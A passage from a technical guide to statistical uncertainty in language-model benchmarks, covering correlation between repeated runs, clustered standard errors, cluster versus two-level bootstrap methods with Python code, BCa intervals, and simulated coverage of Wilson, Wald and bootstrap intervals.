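If the evaluator had run each prompt only once and got the same score, the new-prompt interval would have been 0.711 to 0.867. The other four runs of each prompt narrowed it only slightly, and even unlimited runs would narrow it only to 0.724 to 0.859. Running each of 198 prompts once would give a narrower interval, 0.739 to 0.850.

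The effective-sample-size method is approximate because it treats an estimated correlation as exact. Resampling whole prompts is an alternative that requires no variance formula.

### Five runs of 99 programming problems

The sizes and the correlation in that case come from Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode study of 16 models. The study used two prompt templates, one with detailed instructions and one with minimal ones, and made 15,840 runs in total. The temperature was 0.3 for the models that accepted a temperature setting. The medians below are for the detailed template and 14 of the models, because the settings of the other two were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control.

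The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The pooled Wilson interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05, close to the 1.99 that the design effect predicts. For the fixed benchmark, it was too wide by a median factor of 1.96.

The two factors are similar because of the number of runs per problem. With five runs, they are equal when the correlation is 0.75. With 20 runs and the same correlation, the pooled interval would still be about twice too wide for the fixed benchmark, but it would be almost four times too narrow for new problems. If an evaluator pools the runs, collecting more per problem therefore makes the error for new problems worse.

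The correlation varied considerably between models. The widths below are in percentage points, and the last column compares unlimited runs with a single run of each problem.

| Model | Score | Correlation | Pooled width | Width for new problems | Width for these problems | Most that repetition can narrow the new-problem interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 2% |
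| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 23% |

For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by at most 14%. Five runs already achieve about 11%.

Zhou and colleagues also checked coverage by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of three models. The pooled 95% interval contained the pass rate on new prompts in only 60% to 72% of the datasets, but it contained the average pass rate on the fixed problems in at least 99.6%. The interval from the fixed-benchmark formula contained that average in 91% to 94.5%, slightly below the intended 95%.

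When Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models by score, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs were too close to separate at the 95% level, including those among the top three models. The three pairs that did separate had gaps of at least 6.9 points, and no gap of 5.5 points or less was enough. Pooling isn't really the cause, although Zhou and colleagues present the result as a correction to pooled intervals. A simple test that treats all 495 runs of each model as independent separates the same three pairs. This test makes two errors that roughly cancel here. It ignores the correlation between runs of one problem, which makes the uncertainty look too small, and it ignores that both models attempted the same problems, which makes the uncertainty look too large. The ranking result mainly shows that 99 problems are too few to separate models with similar scores.

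### Whether the correlation is this high elsewhere

Zhou and colleagues studied one benchmark at one low temperature and warn that the ceiling on repetition could be higher elsewhere. At higher temperatures, models usually vary more between runs, which raises W. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher W.

Wang's comparisons between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, suggest that temperature affects where variation comes from. Most of the variation was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, though the total was similar. For a single model, the identity B + W = m(1 − m) would predict a similar total, since it depends only on the average score.

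Wang also found that, for a model with average score m, the pass rates of individual questions fit a Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution well. This distribution implies a correlation of exactly 0.5 for any m. At that correlation, repeated runs could narrow an interval for new prompts by up to 29%, twice as much as for the median model on LeetCode.

Li and colleagues' results for a more recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggest a similar correlation between runs of the same task. If the model's pass rates on their business tasks follow a beta distribution, its average pass rate and the shares of tasks it passed or failed all 20 times imply a correlation of a little under 0.5. With 20 runs per task, the design effect would then be about 10, and pooling the runs would make the interval for new tasks about three times too narrow.

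Repeated judgments can still be highly correlated at a higher temperature. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, used seven open-weight models as graders. Each model judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per response at a temperature of 0.7. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments of a response therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated grader, ten more judgments would raise that number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

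These graders had at most 32 billion parameters and gave only a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves less room for variation than a long program or an agent's work. The result still matters to evaluators who use a model to mark outputs, because running the same grader again mostly repeats its mistakes.

None of these formulas account for the effect of rewording the prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance for a given model and temperature into nine parts, some of which come from wording. In Zhou and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1% with the detailed template and 48.3% with the minimal one. With 99 problems, they could not reliably detect a template effect smaller than about 5 points. The median correlation was 0.77 with the minimal template, almost the same as with the detailed one.

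### Prompts that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage, several translations of one problem or several tasks from one software project. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it.

The same design effect applies when prompts are grouped by source. With m prompts from each source, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same source.

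Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for this kind of data. The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each prompt's score and adds up the differences within each source. The evaluator then squares these totals, adds them together, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts to get the standard error. The differences within a source tend to cancel if its prompts vary independently, but if the prompts all score on the same side of the mean, the differences accumulate and make the standard error larger.

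Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Prompts that share a source | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one math problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

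MGSM has ten versions of each of its 250 problems, so a ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension but have very different ratios, so the type of benchmark is a poor guide to the size of the correction.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of drawing a fixed number of prompts from fewer sources. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates for grade-school math problems, each with many variants. For each row of the table below, Qiu drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems and compared their scores and 95% intervals with the score on the whole pool.

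| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the real variation more than tripled. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems. Adding variants would barely help, since with 20 templates, doubling the variants of each from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by about 2%.

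Under the design effect, the standard deviation for ten templates should be 2.8 times that for 100, but the measured ratio was about 3.5. The ratio was higher because Qiu drew the 100 templates from a pool of only 250, which made the 100-template scores unusually stable. When the target is the average over a limited pool, drawing a share f of its sources multiplies the between-source variance by 1 − f, because the sample already includes that share of the pool. With this correction, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49 from a small pilot, and the ratio measured on other questions was 3.52.

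The last column of the table shows that resampling whole templates works well when there are many templates but not when there are ten. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories. When a sample of 40 tasks came from two repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage. With one repository, coverage was zero, because every resample contained the same tasks and the interval had no width.

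An evaluation with few sources contains little information about how much sources differ, so Qiu estimated the correlation ρ from other data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On GSM-Symbolic, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the samples with fewer than 100 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu took the estimate from earlier systems' published results, and coverage was 94% to 95%.

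Tasks from the same repository were much less alike than variants of a template, with a typical correlation of about 0.04. Even this weak correlation reduced the ordinary interval's coverage to 83% when 40 tasks came from a single repository.

A high correlation within groups doesn't prove that a shared source is responsible. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of math problems with no source labels, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each sample took all the problems from 12 of the groups, the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well. But this variation came from differences between samples in their mix of subjects and difficulty, and it disappeared when every sample had the same mix. Evaluators should therefore hold the mix constant before measuring the remaining correlation.

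The GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, at a temperature of 0.6, so the correlation measured there may not apply to other models. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation varied substantially between systems. The widened intervals also worked less well for pass@16, with coverage of 85% for 20 templates and 76% for 10.

When a benchmark has several prompts from the same source and runs each prompt repeatedly, the evaluator can compute an interval that treats whole sources as the independent units. This allows for correlation between runs as well as between prompts, because all runs of a prompt belong to the same source.

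### Thousands of runs of a few conditions

Pooling is most misleading when an experiment has very many runs but few distinct conditions. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had four models play four games against opponents of ten levels of sophistication, with information about the opponent given in one of four ways. Each model played each of the 160 combinations of game, opponent level and information type 20 times, for about 3,200 runs per model.

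The researchers calculated Wilson intervals for each model's accuracy, then recalculated the intervals by resampling whole combinations. The resampled intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider. This corresponds to a design effect of about 17, so 3,200 runs gave as much precision as roughly 190 independent ones, not many more than the number of combinations. When they combined all four models, the factor rose to 7.6 because each combination then contained 80 correlated runs instead of 20, and the design effect grows with the number of correlated runs per combination.

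The temperature of 0.2 probably raised the correlation. The population that the wider intervals describe is also unclear. Zhang and Sarkar chose the games and opponent levels deliberately and tested every combination, so the 160 combinations are not a random sample. The wider intervals suit a claim about how the models would play in other, similar conditions. Even the Wilson intervals are likely to be too wide for average accuracy in exactly these conditions.

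Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, provide a more extreme case. They altered a model's internal activity at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which position had changed. In one experiment, they combined alterations from two positions, and Qwen3-4B named a particular one of the two in 38.0% of 1.62 million trials. The pooled Wilson interval runs from 37.9% to 38.1%, but resampling the ten positions gives 32.3% to 42.6%, about 70 times as wide. Zou and colleagues report both intervals and call the second deliberately conservative, but Qiu's results suggest that it may still be too narrow because it resamples only ten positions.

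## Bootstrapping prompts and runs

The variance formulas for a benchmark apply to averages, such as the overall pass rate. The bootstrap also works for many other scores. It draws new datasets from the observed one, recalculates the score on each and uses the spread of these scores to estimate the uncertainty.

Ideally, an evaluator would measure that spread by collecting many new sets of prompts from the population, but most have only one set. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing from the observed sample as if it were the population. The evaluator draws prompts with replacement to build new datasets, called resamples, each as large as the original. A resample can therefore contain one prompt three times and another not at all. Without replacement, every resample would contain the same prompts and give the same score.

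### An example with five prompts

Suppose we run a model three times on each of five prompts. A real evaluation needs far more prompts, but five make the steps easy to follow by hand.

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 |
| D | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| E | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |

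The score is 9 passes in 15 runs, or 0.6. To make a resample, the evaluator draws five prompts at random with replacement and takes all three runs of each. Drawing B, E, A, B and D gives 3 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 passes and a score of 0.667. Drawing C, D, D, E and A gives 7 passes and a score of 0.467.

Software usually repeats this thousands of times and sorts the scores. The 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th. This example has only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so we can count them all. Three or fewer passes occur in 2.0% of the draws and four or fewer in 4.7%, so the 2.5th percentile is 4 passes in 15. Thirteen or fewer occur in 96.4% and fourteen or fewer in 99.0%, so the 97.5th percentile is 14 in 15. The interval is therefore 0.267 to 0.933.

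### Three ways to resample

The example used the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole prompts and keeps their runs together. The two-level bootstrap also resamples the runs within each drawn prompt. If it draws prompt C, it then draws three runs with replacement from C's three runs, so C might contribute its one failure twice. Both methods are meant for the new-prompt target. For the fixed-benchmark target, the evaluator keeps all five prompts in every resample and redraws only the runs within each.

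```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

# y holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,
# with one row per prompt and one column per run
N, R = y.shape

def cluster(y):                       # redraw prompts
    rows = rng.integers(N, size=N)
    return y[rows]

def two_level(y):                     # redraw prompts, then runs
    rows = rng.integers(N, size=N)
    cols = rng.integers(R, size=(N, R))
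    return y[rows[:, None], cols]

def fixed_benchmark(y):               # redraw runs only
    cols = rng.integers(R, size=(N, R))
    return y[np.arange(N)[:, None], cols]

def interval(y, resample, score=np.mean, draws=10_000):
    scores = [score(resample(y)) for _ in range(draws)]
    return np.quantile(scores, [0.025, 0.975])
```

Counting every possible draw gives these intervals for the five prompts:

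| Method | Redraws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Prompts | 0.267 to 0.933 |
| Two-level | Prompts, then runs | 0.200 to 0.933 |
| Fixed-benchmark | Runs only | 0.467 to 0.733 |

Authors use the names inconsistently, so a report should state what was redrawn. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026), which tests agents in Minecraft, uses "hierarchical bootstrap" to mean redrawing episodes within each task, so its intervals describe only those tasks. Other authors use the same name for the two-level bootstrap.

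The fixed-benchmark version gives intervals that are too narrow when each prompt has few runs. In the example, prompts A, B and E contribute no variation, because resampling three passes always gives three passes. Yet a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.8 passes all three runs about half the time. With R runs per prompt, the variance within a prompt's observed runs is on average (R − 1)/R times the true variance of a run, so the interval is √((R − 1)/R) times as wide as it should be. This factor is zero for one run, which gives an interval of zero width, and rises to 0.71 for two runs, 0.82 for three, 0.89 for five and 0.99 for fifty.

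Multiplying the distance from the score to each end of the interval by √(R/(R − 1)) corrects this and widens the example's interval to 0.437–0.763. In simulations based on their LeetCode results, Zhou and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval covered the fixed-benchmark average only 86% to 91% of the time. For a plain average, the standard error √(W/(NR)) already includes the correction and needs no resampling.

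### A simulation of the main methods

In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed published a simulation that tests several bootstrap methods against a known accuracy. The simulated model assigns one of four labels to each input and is right 70% of the time. Each trial had 200 prompts with five runs each, and each interval used 5,000 resamples. The engineers counted how often each method's 95% interval contained 0.70 over 2,000 trials.

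| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Two-level bootstrap | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Redraw prompts, then pick one of the five runs | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Merge the five runs by majority vote, then redraw prompts | 0% | 8.9 points |

With 2,000 trials, a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The cluster bootstrap's result is therefore consistent with exactly 95% coverage, and its intervals were also the narrowest.

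Picking one run per prompt in each resample gives an interval that is too wide for the reported score, even if the product calls the model only once per request. The score averages five runs per prompt and each resample uses only one, so the interval shows the uncertainty of a less precise score. It was as wide as the interval from an evaluation with a single run per prompt.

Majority voting failed because it changes the quantity being estimated. If there were only two labels and every prompt had a pass rate of 0.7, a vote of five runs would be right 84% of the time. An interval around 84% will miss the true pass rate of 70%, and adding prompts makes the miss more certain. Coverage was 95.3% with two runs, because breaking ties at random makes a vote of two equivalent to a single run.

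### Why the two-level bootstrap is too wide

The two-level bootstrap counts some of the run-to-run noise twice. The prompts' observed pass rates already include this noise, so their variance averages B + W/R, where B is the between-prompt variance and W is the within-prompt variance. Redrawing prompts reproduces this variation, so the cluster bootstrap gives the score a variance of about (B + W/R)/N, which is correct for new prompts.

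The two-level bootstrap then redraws R runs from a prompt whose observed rate is q, which adds a variance of q(1 − q)/R. Averaged over prompts, q(1 − q) is W(R − 1)/R, for the same reason that the fixed-benchmark version is too narrow. The extra variance for each prompt is therefore W(R − 1)/R², and the total for the score is

[B + W/R + W(R − 1)/R²]/N

Dividing this by the correct variance and taking the square root shows how much too wide the interval is. In terms of the intraclass correlation ρ, the factor is

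√(1 + [(1 − ρ)(R − 1)/R²] / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/R])

| Correlation between runs of a prompt | Excess width with five runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 0.025 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.744 | 2.5% |

The correlation in Indeed's simulation was about 0.025, and the two-level intervals were 31% wider than the cluster intervals, as the formula predicts. An interval 31% too wide extends about 2.57 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which gives 99% coverage. Adding prompts does not help, since the two-level intervals were also 31% wider with 100 prompts and with 400.

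That correlation is unusually low because the simulation had no very easy or very hard prompts. The four labels had pass rates between 62% and 77%, and every prompt with the same label had the same rate. Pass rates in real benchmarks often vary far more from prompt to prompt. Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode study found a median correlation of 0.744, and at that level the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

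Zhou and colleagues used the two-level bootstrap, knowing that it counts some noise twice. In their simulations with 99 problems, its intervals covered the true rate 94.9% to 95.6% of the time, versus 93.5% to 94.8% for the cluster bootstrap. Percentile intervals are slightly too narrow with that many prompts, and the double counting roughly offset this. But the two errors cancel only when the correlation is high enough, so this is a weak reason to prefer the two-level method in general.

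Correlations are often low when the score is a difference between two similar systems, because the lasting differences in difficulty cancel and mostly noise remains. One study measured how much five models gained from reasoning step by step on math and biology questions. The correlation between repeated measurements of a question's gain ranged from about 0 to 0.89. With five runs, two-level intervals would be about 34% too wide at a correlation of 0 and 1% too wide at 0.89.

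Earlier statistical work also supports the cluster bootstrap. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, studied two mathematical models of grouped data and found that the cluster bootstrap's variance estimates are consistent under both, meaning that they approach the true variance as the amount of data grows. They also found "excess variation" in the two-level method. However, their cluster bootstrap underestimated the variance when there were few groups. This is compatible with consistency, which concerns only large samples, and coverage can still be poor with fewer than about 100 prompts.

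*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling at every level, redrawing the scenarios within each app, then the environment settings, then the runs. It reports a simulation in which all the levels were necessary, giving the example that coverage falls too low when scenarios are not redrawn. That is a good reason to redraw scenarios, which the cluster bootstrap also does. The derivation above shows that redrawing runs as well adds variance that the scenario scores already contain.

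*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples only tasks, because all attempts at a task share its goal, tools and environment. By the same reasoning, when prompts share a source, it is better to resample whole sources, although this becomes unreliable with only a few sources.

### Whether averages need a bootstrap

Miller considers bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". With many prompts, the central limit theorem makes the average score approximately normal, so the standard error calculated from the prompts' averages is enough. Miller notes that bootstrapping the standard error is still common, for example in OpenAI's evaluation software.

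Indeed's engineers agree in part. With 200 prompts and five runs, the normal interval covered the true rate 94.7% of the time and was 5.94 points wide on average, compared with 95.2% and 5.92 points for the cluster bootstrap. They call the choice "a wash" for accuracy and note that the bootstrap is still valid when it isn't needed. They recommend it for anyone who wants a single method, because the same code works when the score or the number of runs changes, whereas a formula may need a new derivation.

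Miller's argument is stronger for plain averages. The bootstrap and the formula estimate the same variance, but the formula is shorter and gives the same answer every time. Indeed's argument is about convenience, and it becomes stronger when a report contains several kinds of score.

For a single prompt, the bootstrap is a poor choice. In Efron's simplest example, each data point is zero or one, and the bootstrap variance is the same as the variance used in the Wald interval. After 9 passes in 10 runs, the percentile interval is 0.7 to 1. After 10 passes in 10 runs, every resample contains only passes, so the interval has no width. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals have positive width even in that case.

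### Scores that are harder to handle with formulas

To get an interval for pass^k, the evaluator calculates each prompt's estimate, C(x, k)/C(R, k), once and then redraws prompts as before. In the example with three runs, the estimates of pass^2 are 1 for A and B, 1/3 for C, and 0 for D and E. Their average is 0.467, and the cluster bootstrap interval is 0.067 to 0.867. In code, only the score function changes:

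```python
from scipy.special import comb

def pass_hat_2(y):
    x = y.sum(axis=1)
    return np.mean(comb(x, 2) / comb(y.shape[1], 2))

interval(y, cluster, score=pass_hat_2)
```

Because this score is still an average over prompts, Miller's standard error would also work if there are many prompts. Unlike that standard error, the bootstrap can reflect the skewed distribution that results when most prompts have estimates at or near 0.

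The two-level method suits pass^k less well than the pass rate because it also shifts the scores. It can draw the same successful run twice and count it as two successes. In the example, pass^2 averages 0.511 across the two-level resamples, but the estimate from the data is 0.467. The bias can be very large when k is close to R. A prompt that passes four of its five runs has an estimated pass^5 of 0, but its pass^5 averages 0.8⁵, or 0.33, when its runs are redrawn. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) describes the same problem for a measure of agreement within groups and recommends the cluster bootstrap for this reason.

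F-scores are a clearer case for the bootstrap. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it detects), so it is not an average over prompts. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested how well models identify five features of the dialect and averaged the five F1 scores. It redrew the 100 conversation segments 10,000 times and recalculated everything from the new counts each time. Redrawing individual decisions would have ignored that decisions about the same segment can be related.

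Ratios such as cost per solved task also need to be bootstrapped by prompt. The evaluator redraws prompts and divides each resample's total cost by its number of passes. If hard prompts cost more and pass less often, the resamples preserve that relationship, whereas separate intervals for cost and pass rate would lose it.

A ratio is undefined in any resample where its denominator is zero. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models' defenses against AI-generated scams and bootstraps over 20 families of scenarios, drops these resamples, which is reasonable if they are rare. But if only two of the 20 families contained cases that counted toward the denominator, about 12% of resamples would miss both. Evaluators who drop resamples should therefore report how many, because a large share means the ratio depends on very few prompts.

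Some scores come from fitting a statistical model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the estimate in January 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than five times as far from the estimate as the lower end, and an interval of the same width centered on the estimate would start below zero.

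METR redraws families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts, and recalculates each task's weight before refitting the model. An exact formula for the uncertainty would be hard to derive. Redrawing tasks and attempts may make the interval wider than necessary, through the same double counting as in the two-level bootstrap, but we can't use the formula for averages to calculate how much wider.

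The bootstrap works for the average response time but is less reliable for the slowest responses. A longer version of Hesterberg's *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2015) explains that the method works poorly for statistics that depend on a few observations and fails entirely for the maximum. No resample can contain a response slower than the slowest one observed. The 99th percentile of 200 response times depends on the slowest two or three, so the bootstrap would give little information about how slow the worst responses might be.

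### Correcting for skew

The percentile interval works best when a bootstrap score is equally likely to fall above or below the observed score, and when the standard error doesn't depend on the true value. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, adjusts for departures from both conditions. It uses the same resamples but takes different percentiles from the sorted list. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the position of each end as

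Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution, and z is −1.96 for the lower end of the interval and 1.96 for the upper end. The bias correction, z₀, is the number for which Φ(z₀) equals the share of resampled scores below the observed score. The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. For an average over N prompts, a is the skewness of the prompts' scores divided by 6√N. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula gives the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

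Suppose a model runs 100 prompts once each and passes 90. The acceleration is −0.044 and the bias correction is −0.043, so BCa takes roughly the 1.2nd and 95.8th percentiles. This changes the interval from 0.84–0.95 to 0.83–0.95, which is slightly closer to the Wilson interval of 0.826–0.945.

With pass/fail data, many resampled scores exactly equal the observed score, so the bias correction depends on how these ties are counted. In this example, 41.7% of resamples fall below the observed score of 0.9 and 13.2% tie with it. Counting only those below would give a bias correction of −0.21 and move the interval's ends to the 0.5th and 92.1st percentiles. The statistics program MedCalc avoids this by counting half of the ties as below.

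The benefit of BCa depends on how skewed the score is. For accuracy, Indeed found no measurable improvement. For Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, BCa raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 points. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) tested 95% intervals on simulated log-normal data, which have a long upper tail, as costs and response times often do.

| Number of values | Formula using the t distribution | Percentile bootstrap | BCa bootstrap |
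|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| 200 | 92.4% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

BCa did best at every sample size. The t formula's poor result at 50 values is harder to accept, because Hesterberg finds percentile intervals less accurate than t intervals in small samples. BCa is a sensible choice for average cost or latency, but it estimates its two corrections from the same data. Indeed points out that these estimates are least reliable when there are few prompts and the skew is strong, which is when the correction matters most.

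### How many resamples to draw

The random draws add some noise, which shrinks as the number of resamples grows. DiCiccio and Efron suggest about 2,000 resamples for a confidence interval and say about 200 are enough for a standard error. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and 15,000 when accuracy matters, arguing that resampling now takes little computer time and that two people who analyze the same data should get nearly the same answer.

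The figure of 15,000 comes from requiring the interval's lower end to fall between the 2.25th and 2.75th percentiles of the full bootstrap distribution 95% of the time. With r resamples, the share below the true 2.5th percentile has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975/r), and 1.96 times this is 0.0025 when r is about 15,000.

Two thousand resamples can be too few to compare the widths of bootstrap intervals. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000, and for 4 of their 16 models the cluster interval was slightly wider than the two-level interval, although in theory it should be narrower. With 2,000 resamples, the width of an 18-point interval varies from random resampling alone with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is enough to explain the reversals. With 10,000, the standard deviation falls below 0.2 points.

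For a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, 10,000 resamples usually take seconds, and recording the random seed lets others reproduce the exact interval. If a decision changes with the seed, the evaluator should draw more resamples. Extra resamples reduce the noise from random resampling, but not the uncertainty from testing only a few prompts, such as 20.

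## How the intervals perform with few data or near-perfect scores

The true pass rate in a real evaluation is unknown, so researchers use simulations to check how often an interval contains it. They pick a true rate, generate thousands of artificial evaluations from it, calculate an interval for each and count how many intervals contain the true rate. Most of the simulations below treat each question, run once, as an independent trial. Their results therefore also apply to repeated runs of a single prompt, but not directly to many prompts with several runs each.

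### Evaluations of 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the coverage figures barely changed.

The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the intended level at every sample size. The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short with few questions, and even with 100 questions the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Agresti and Coull found a similar average coverage, 92.2%, for the Wald interval at that size.

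Raising the confidence level is a poor fix for the Wald interval. When Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals with the same actual coverage, the Wald and bootstrap intervals were wider than they needed to be. Brown and colleagues calculated that a 99% Wald interval from 20 runs covers the true rate only 88.3% of the time on average. With 45 runs or fewer, its coverage doesn't reach 99% at any pass rate.

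The uniform prior did well partly because of how the test was set up. If the true rates come from the prior, 95% credible intervals contain them exactly 95% of the time on average, whatever the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew true rates from narrower distributions, including one centered on about 0.83, while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. The credible intervals were then too wide when there were few questions, but the excess width shrank quickly as questions were added. Intervals that are too wide waste information, but they are safer than intervals that are too narrow.

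### Twelve true pass rates

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated 2,000 evaluations for each combination of twelve chosen true rates and sample sizes from 10 to 100. Three of the rates are very low (0.02, 0.05 and 0.10), four are very high (0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98), and the other five lie between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a harder test than drawing rates evenly, because seven of the twelve are close to 0 or 1.

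| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst combination | Average coverage with 15 results | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 0.209 | 0.244 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 0.202 | 0.239 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 0.183 | 0.436 |
| BCa bootstrap | 82.4% | 16.6% | 67.8% | 0.201 | 0.464 |
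| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 0.182 | 0.441 |

The interval score in the last column combines width and accuracy, and lower is better. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus, if the interval misses the true rate, 40 times the distance it misses by. The percentile bootstrap gives intervals about 12% narrower than Wilson's, but it misses so often and by so much that its score is nearly twice as high.

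The bootstrap's coverage rises from 69.4% with 15 results to 87.8% with 50 and 91.4% with 100. None of the five versions Arawjo tried averaged more than 85% coverage. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals stayed between 94.6% and 96.3% at every sample size from 15 to 100. The difference between them is too small to matter, and Arawjo recommends Wilson only to stay within one school of statistics.

### Why the bootstrap fails after a perfect score

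Suppose a model's true pass rate is 0.98 and an evaluator runs it 15 times. All 15 runs pass with probability 0.98¹⁵, or 74%. Every bootstrap resample then contains only passes, so the interval is [1, 1] and misses 0.98. The bootstrap interval therefore covers the true rate at most 26% of the time, even if it contains 0.98 whenever at least one run fails. The Wald interval has the same limit, because its estimated standard error is zero after a perfect score.

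| True pass rate | Highest possible coverage, 15 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 79% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.98 | 26% | 45% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 26% | 63% |

When every run passes, drawing more bootstrap resamples can't widen the interval, because there are no failures to draw. The BCa correction can't widen it either, because it only picks different percentiles from a list of identical scores. The same problem occurs when every run fails, as can happen when the pass rate is very low.

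With ten runs and a true rate of 0.98, the bootstrap's coverage can be at most 18%. Arawjo's worst result of 16.6% fits this combination, allowing for some simulation noise. Averaged over the twelve true rates, the limit for 15 results is 73.5% and the bootstrap's actual coverage was 69.4%, so perfect and zero scores account for most of its shortfall at that sample size.

They explain much less of it with 100 results, where the average limit is 97.7% but the coverage was 91.4%. The bootstrap also does badly when there are only one or two failures. After 99 passes in 100, the percentile bootstrap interval is 0.97 to 1, while the Wilson interval is 0.946 to 0.998. The bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary if the true failure rate were the observed 1%. But a model that fails 4% or 5% of the time can also fail just once in 100 runs, and its score would vary much more.

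### Why coverage rises and falls

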